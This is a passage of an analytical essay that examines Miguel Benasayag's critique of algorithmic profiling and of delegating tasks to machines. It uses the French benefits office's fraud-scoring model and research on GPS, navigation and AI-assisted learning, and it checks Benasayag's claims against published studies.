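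La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) describes the version in use since January 2026, which draws on two years of data. It combines two models, one for months in which the office used an official feed of monthly income data and one for months in which it didn't. Each variable has an odds ratio, and a ratio above 1 raises the score. For example, a hypothetical household with odds of 1 to 9 of having been overpaid has a score of 0.10. If it moves into a category with an odds ratio of 2, its odds become 2 to 9 and its score rises to about 0.18, though nobody in the household has done anything wrong. Low income, unemployment, and receiving the minimum income benefit or disability benefits all raise the score.

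According to the Cnaf, inspectors do not see the scores directly but receive the files in order of score. The filing quotes minutes of the Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that inspectors check the top 1% almost exhaustively. In 2021 high scores led to 254,158 checks, equivalent to about 1.9% of claimant households. An internal Cnaf study compared the top 5% of scores with all claimants in 2024 and found that people on the minimum income, housing aid and the allowance for disabled children, among other benefits, were overrepresented in the top group. The Cnaf disputes that the study reliably shows discrimination. It says that the targeting falls more on poorer households "by construction", though less on those with no income, and that selecting at random or by payment size would also burden some groups more than others.

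Benasayag's steps fit this system unevenly. The modelling is clear, and so are the modules, since each feature of a household has its own weight. The system also evaluates claimants constantly, but they have not come to want this, and 25 organisations are now asking the court to ban it. They also found someone to get angry with, which Benasayag said the algorithm makes impossible. The profile Benasayag describes is transparent to the person as well as to others, but for a long time claimants could not see how the office rated them. The Cnaf published the code of the current version only on 15 January 2026, and in February the claimants were still waiting for the version in use when they sued. The system also matches Rouvroy's description only partly, because many of its variables are categories that the administration had defined beforehand.

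The inference about decisions fits best, and the lawyers are arguing over a very similar point. European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The Cnaf says that a score is not a decision, but the claimants say it is, because it largely determines who gets checked. They rely on a 2023 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision.

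The claimants filed their case with the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. A year later the national ombudsperson sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirmed serious discrimination. In January 2026 the association expected a hearing that spring and wanted the judges to refer the matter to the EU court. It is unclear whether they have ruled since. Cnaf points to its charter on algorithms and an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations. It also reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million. That total covers checks of every kind, so it does not show how much the score contributes.

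### What the distinction adds

A complaint about discrimination compares groups, so it would no longer apply if the Cnaf removed the unjustified differences between them, but Benasayag's complaint would remain. Suppose a score that is perfectly fair between groups puts a woman near the top of the list because her income varies from month to month. Her income varies because she takes whatever shifts fit around her father's dialysis, which the file has no field for. She has no grievance as a member of a group, but the office has selected her based on a record whose meaning she had no chance to explain.

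This adds something to the critique, though less than Benasayag's language suggests. She can explain herself once an inspector calls, so the office leaves out the unrecorded facts only while it is choosing whom to check. Lawyers would also say, without any philosophy of existence, that her grievance is the lack of a hearing. The distinction adds a reason for wanting the hearing, which is that she understands her situation in a way that no outside description can replace.

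Minutes of a Cnaf ethics working group (Cnaf, 2025) note that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up targeting models, which would mean choosing whom to check at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. Random selection takes even less account of the woman's life than a score does. Benasayag should still prefer it, because he objects more to the claim to know her than to impersonal treatment, and random selection involves no such claim.

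Handing the choice back to people does not solve the problem either. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that police officers already trigger several thousand benefit checks a year, and that they need only suspect someone, without giving reasons. The association documented checks on "yellow vest" protesters whom police had arrested at a demonstration. A former inspector told the association that colleagues note the number plates outside a female claimant's house and ask the police who owns the cars, to find out whether she really lives alone. A published formula has obvious advantages over this, because claimants can read it, test it and challenge it in court, and its results don't depend on an official's resentment of demonstrators.

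Benasayag could fairly reply that he never proposed officials' hunches as the alternative, and that the officer with a suspicion also judges from outside, by a label. That reply preserves the distinction but weakens his political argument. If a policeman can reduce someone to a profile by looking at their street and clothes, algorithms are not the source of the problem. But they make it possible to treat 13 million households this way every month, which no police force could manage.

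Griziotti (2026), in *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the whole opposition between AI and the human. He asks who builds these systems, in whose interests and within what relations of power. His leading examples come from war and include Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used to select targets. He criticizes mainstream talk about AI and offers a rival account more than a reply to Benasayag. His criticism applies only partly to Benasayag, because Griziotti objects to treating human beings as fully formed before they encounter machines, and Benasayag does not see them that way either.

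Griziotti asks why officials built a model to find people who had received too much, but not one to find people who had never claimed what they were owed. This is a question about interests, and the distinction cannot answer it. Benasayag does have a political account. He told Liaudat that the new right no longer serves nation, religion or race but functioning itself. When its leaders say that people will suffer and things will then go well, he takes "things" to mean the system, not the people. This describes the rhetoric well, but it makes functioning sound like a force that nobody in particular profits from, and Griziotti would want to know who does. Yet a change of ownership would not be enough for the woman with the irregular income. Griziotti's alternatives include data cooperatives, and one run by claimants could still rank its members by score and have no field for her father.

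## What handing tasks to machines does to people

Benasayag thinks that digital machines also change the people who use them, even if no office scores those people. He attributes this to the delegation of functions, in which a body or brain stops performing a task because another being or a device now performs it. He explains the idea in interviews from 2017 onwards and in his 2025 article on algorithmic colonialism. Delegation is normal in biology, and he told Parera and colleagues that dogs and humans handed functions to each other as they evolved together. He is concerned about what happens to the capacity that delegation frees. Either people find a new use for it, which he calls recycling, or it withers like an unused muscle.

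Withering would explain how functioning could displace existing without anybody choosing it. Someone who follows a GPS has less reason to notice a steep street or a bend in the river, so they experience less of the city and rely more on information about it. Benasayag told Pratiques that people also adapt to the categories of the machine that took over the task. He thinks this makes the work of engineers who build humanoid robots easier, because people are becoming simpler as the robots become more lifelike. He sees a similar change in his own profession. He told Parera and colleagues that 99% of psychologists regarded remote consultations as heresy before the pandemic, and that they all now offer them without having thought about it. The figure is an impression, but the example shows how a practice can change without anyone deciding to change it.

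### Speech, writing and the algorithm

Benasayag counts three great delegations in human history. The first, speech, let people learn of a danger without meeting it, since one person could tell another that there was a hole ahead. The second, writing, let them store what they had previously remembered, and in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates worries that it will weaken memory. Benasayag thinks both distanced people somewhat from bodily experience, but that people then made them their own. He told Liaudat that thousands of languages developed because people needed to say different things in Asia than in the Caribbean. Poets learned to suggest in writing what nobody can write down. In the 2025 article, Benasayag says that a bad poet gives up at once and writes "I have no words", while a good one fails only after pushing language to its limit.

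The third delegation, to digital machines, has taken about forty years and reached nearly everyone. A boy in Jujuy, in northern Argentina, uses the same interface as a child in Zurich, though it has far less to do with his world. Benasayag concludes that the brain has not had time to recycle the areas freed by this delegation, and that they atrophy.

This argument mixes two timescales. Writing is about five thousand years old, which is too recent for brains to have evolved for it, and most people could not read until a few generations ago, so each reader's brain has to adapt afresh. Dehaene and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned adults who had learned to read in childhood, adults who had learned late, and adults who had never learned. Even in the late learners, part of the visual cortex had come to respond to written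 words. Recycling within one brain takes years of practice, while inventing new practices, such as poetry, can take centuries. Benasayag's point about speed is plausible as a claim about culture, but it gives little reason to think that brains can't keep up.

### The taxi drivers

Benasayag's main evidence that delegation causes atrophy is research on taxi drivers who use GPS. He has described it differently over the years.

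| Interview | Who did the research | Drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pratiques, 2017 | Other laboratories | Drivers who use GPS all the time | The "subcortical nuclei" that map time and space atrophy |
| Berthier, 2021 | Unclear | London drivers without GPS, Paris drivers with it | In three years the nuclei shrank in all the Paris drivers, reversibly |
| Liaudat, 2024 | Benasayag's group | New drivers in London without GPS and in Paris with it | After three years the Paris drivers' nuclei were "little developed" |
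| Parera and colleagues, 2025 | Benasayag's group, as pioneers | Drivers who were starting to use GPS | The nuclei atrophy, with the same result in 120 repetitions |

People simplify in interviews, and some of these differences may not matter, but the difference between "shrank" and "little developed" does. If new drivers in London developed these brain areas and new drivers in Paris did not, the two groups would differ after three years without anyone's brain shrinking. To show atrophy, researchers would have to scan the same drivers before and after they started using GPS.

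The comparison between cities also fails to separate the effect of GPS from that of training. Licensed London cab drivers work without GPS, as Positive News' *Why London's black cabbies are being hailed for brain research* notes, but they have also spent years memorising the city's streets, which could explain a difference between them and Parisian drivers. A better study would randomly assign GPS to some drivers in one city.

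Benasayag doesn't name a journal, co-author or publication date for the study in any of the four interviews. Two web searches found no study that fits his descriptions, though neither covered the medical databases. He also told Parera and colleagues that the study cost nothing, which is odd if it involved three years of brain scans in two countries. A result that researchers had repeated 120 times should be easy to find, so the claim deserves little weight until someone produces the publication.

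The well-known research on taxi drivers' brains, by the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues in London, concerns learning a city rather than using GPS. In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, Maguire and Gadian (2000) compared licensed taxi drivers with people who did not drive taxis, looking at the hippocampus, which helps people form memories and find their way. The 16 drivers had 14.3 years' experience on average, according to Memory Key's *Latest London taxi driver study shows brain changes driven by learning* (2012). The back of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers and the front was smaller, and both differences were greater in those who had driven for longer.

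Driving or stress might have caused this, so Maguire's team compared taxi drivers with bus drivers who had similar experience and stress levels but followed fixed routes. In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), the taxi drivers again had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. That left the possibility that people with unusual brains become taxi drivers, so Woollett and Maguire followed 79 trainees and 31 other people for about four years (described in Scientific American's *Cache Cab*). The two groups' hippocampi were alike at the start. By the end, the back part had grown in the trainees who qualified, and no other part of their brains had changed, as Maguire explained in The Naked Scientists' *Navigating a Taxi Driver's Brain*.

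This is good evidence that intensive learning changes the adult brain, although the trainees who qualified may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways. It supports Benasayag's comparison with a muscle only on the effects of exercise, since drivers who never learn the streets would miss the growth rather than lose anything. *Talent in the taxi* (Woollett, Spiers and Maguire, 2009) offers the nearest evidence on disuse. It looked at a small number of retired drivers and found hints that the enlargement recedes, though even that would be a return towards the ordinary size.

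For *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers and found that spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. The heavier users had not turned to GPS because they thought they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that poor navigation explains their heavy use. But 13 people is a very small sample, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use GPS. The tests measured performance, which can decline through lack of practice or a change of strategy without any loss of brain tissue.

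### Skill and memory with AI

Benasayag makes a similar claim about children and calculators. He told Berthier that he had been doing long division with his ten-year-old daughter. Pressing a button would have given the answer at once, but something different would have happened in her head.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports Benasayag on learning. Nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but pupils who had used it scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI than those who had never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as those of pupils who had practised without AI. Because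 the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the ordinary chatbot very probably caused the lower exam scores.

Adults show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had not finished significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

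Both experiments tested skills that people had not yet acquired. The evidence on skills they already had is weaker but more worrying. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Before the introduction, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The comparison covered 1,443 patients but was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

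None of these studies measured brain tissue. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) did record brain activity while 54 adults wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain areas, and many of them struggled to quote from an essay they had just finished. But a person who does less of the writing would presumably show less of the activity that goes with it, so the weaker connectivity is not evidence of atrophy. The published research supports a more modest claim than Benasayag's: people who let a machine do a task often learn less and may perform worse without it.

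Benasayag's colleagues have raised a different objection. When *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* came out, he expected neuroscientists to dispute its claims about the brain, but he told Pratiques that they agreed with him. They said the brain would become simpler because machines connected to it would do part of its work, and asked why that was a problem. The doctors in Poland suggest one answer, which is that the machine may be unavailable when a patient needs it. But engineers could make it more reliable. Benasayag's deeper reason has to be that finding one's way through a city is part of living there. More evidence about the hippocampus would not settle whether he is right.

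### A partner without a body

In his 2026 interviews, Benasayag focuses more on what happens when people talk to machines. In *Crediamo di programmare l'AI, ma sono le macchine a cambiarci*, published in Giornale di Brescia in June, he repeats that a machine has no inner life, desire or body. He adds that it is wholly coherent and unambiguous, since even its mistakes are only technical, whereas human beings have irrational desires and do not fully agree even with themselves. He fears that people who spend their time with such a partner, often with some affection, will gradually lose this complexity. He says research, which he does not name, shows that machines are shaping people, even though people believe they are shaping the machines to their needs. The change is easy to miss, he adds, because it is not visible in the body.

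In an October interview, *Asimilarse al tiempo de la máquina es aplastar el tiempo biológico* (Gareca, 2026), Benasayag says that people who adapt to the machine's time crush biological and cultural time. Brecha's *La IA está colonizando la vida y el cerebro*, also an October interview, reports his concern that the brain is increasingly separated from the body.

"Wholly coherent" is a poor description of a language model, which can contradict itself from one conversation to the next. Benasayag's argument works better if the important difference is that the machine needs nothing from the user, whereas a friend gets tired, has troubles and sometimes wants to talk about something else. In 2017 he told Pratiques about an app that profiles a man until it finds the comforting words that his wife cannot. Friends of his in robotics saw nothing wrong with such a companion.

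Researchers can test whether such companions make people worse at dealing with one another. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most ended up lonelier and socialised less with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

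### Hybridisation without colonisation

Benasayag does not recommend giving the machines up. In the 2025 article he argues that technology has already altered every living thing on Earth, if only through pollution, so there is no purely human place to retreat to. He also thinks life without digital tools takes too much effort. He told Berthier that choosing such a life was like helping comrades escape from prison. He and his friends had to ask whether the escaped man could act outside, or would need so much hiding and support that he was better off inside. He says a word processor is far more practical than a typewriter for writing subversive books.

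Benasayag's alternative is hybridisation, in which a living being and a machine combine into something new while each keeps its own nature. He calls it colonisation when the machine's logic displaces that of the living being. He told Liaudat that true hybridisation requires people to recognise that living beings and machines differ in kind, and he compares colleagues who see only a difference of degree with colonisers who regarded Indigenous people as incomplete Europeans. The comparison is unfair, because someone can believe that brains are a kind of machine without wanting people to be more like computers. The requirement is also a poor guide in practice, since a taxi driver who relies on GPS will forget the streets just as quickly if he shares Benasayag's philosophy. Benasayag gave Parera and colleagues a more useful criterion, that colonisation means atrophy and a loss of the power to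 act.

Benasayag's best example of good hybridisation is a French illustrator who had just finished turning *Cerveau augmenté* into a comic book when ChatGPT began to produce pictures. Asked for a sunset on Mars in the style of Delacroix, it produced four or five within thirty seconds, and the illustrator wondered what was left for him to do. Benasayag advised him to treat the pictures as raw material for his own work, never as the finished product. He gives journalists the same advice. He told Madrussan that it also applies to a teenager who asks ChatGPT what to do about the girl next door and must then work on the answer himself.

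One test of whether the illustrator has succeeded is to take the tool away and see what he can still do. This works for GPS, but writing would fail it too, because few people could recite everything they have on paper. The test should therefore also cover what he does with the time and attention the tool frees, and whether he can now make pictures he couldn't have made before. Benasayag advises Berthier to use machines for a purpose of one's own, so another test is whether the illustrator has such a purpose. If he often rejects all five pictures, he probably does. His own word for it isn't enough, though, since Benasayag believes that the tools also change what people want.

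The advice to treat AI pictures as raw material also overlooks the illustrator's employer. If a publisher pays only for what takes thirty seconds, the illustrator has no time to rework anything. In the same interview, Benasayag mocks the fable of the hummingbird that does its part against a forest fire by carrying drops of water, and says people should be working out how to build a firefighting plane. Advising artists one by one is closer to what the hummingbird does.

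Benasayag's examples of local action are more collective. He thinks resistance starts where people's bodies do not fit the statistics, as with the mothers who oppose the closure of a maternity ward. He also told Liaudat about a Guaraní village in Paraguay that had decided not to connect to the internet before ten at night. This seems a good model, because the villagers made the rule together, can see how it affects their evenings and can drop it if it fails. Another example is harder to judge. During a drought, an Indigenous community in Bolivia refused a water pump because it feared its way of life would not survive such a powerful technique. Benasayag says they may have been right or wrong. Nobody could find out without trying the pump, and refusing it meant living with the drought.

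Benasayag's argument about children rests on the order in which they learn things. In Paliaga (2022), *Ritrovare la sintonia con i ritmi del vivente*, he says that schools should teach children to exist and not to function, and that skills can develop only once a child has a settled structure of their own. Children should get to know plants in a garden before they look them up online. He does not say how a teacher would tell when a child is ready. He told Madrussan that keeping pupils away from generative AI is a lost cause, so the practical question is how they use it. Teachers could try the kind of chatbot used in the Turkish experiment, which offers hints designed by teachers.
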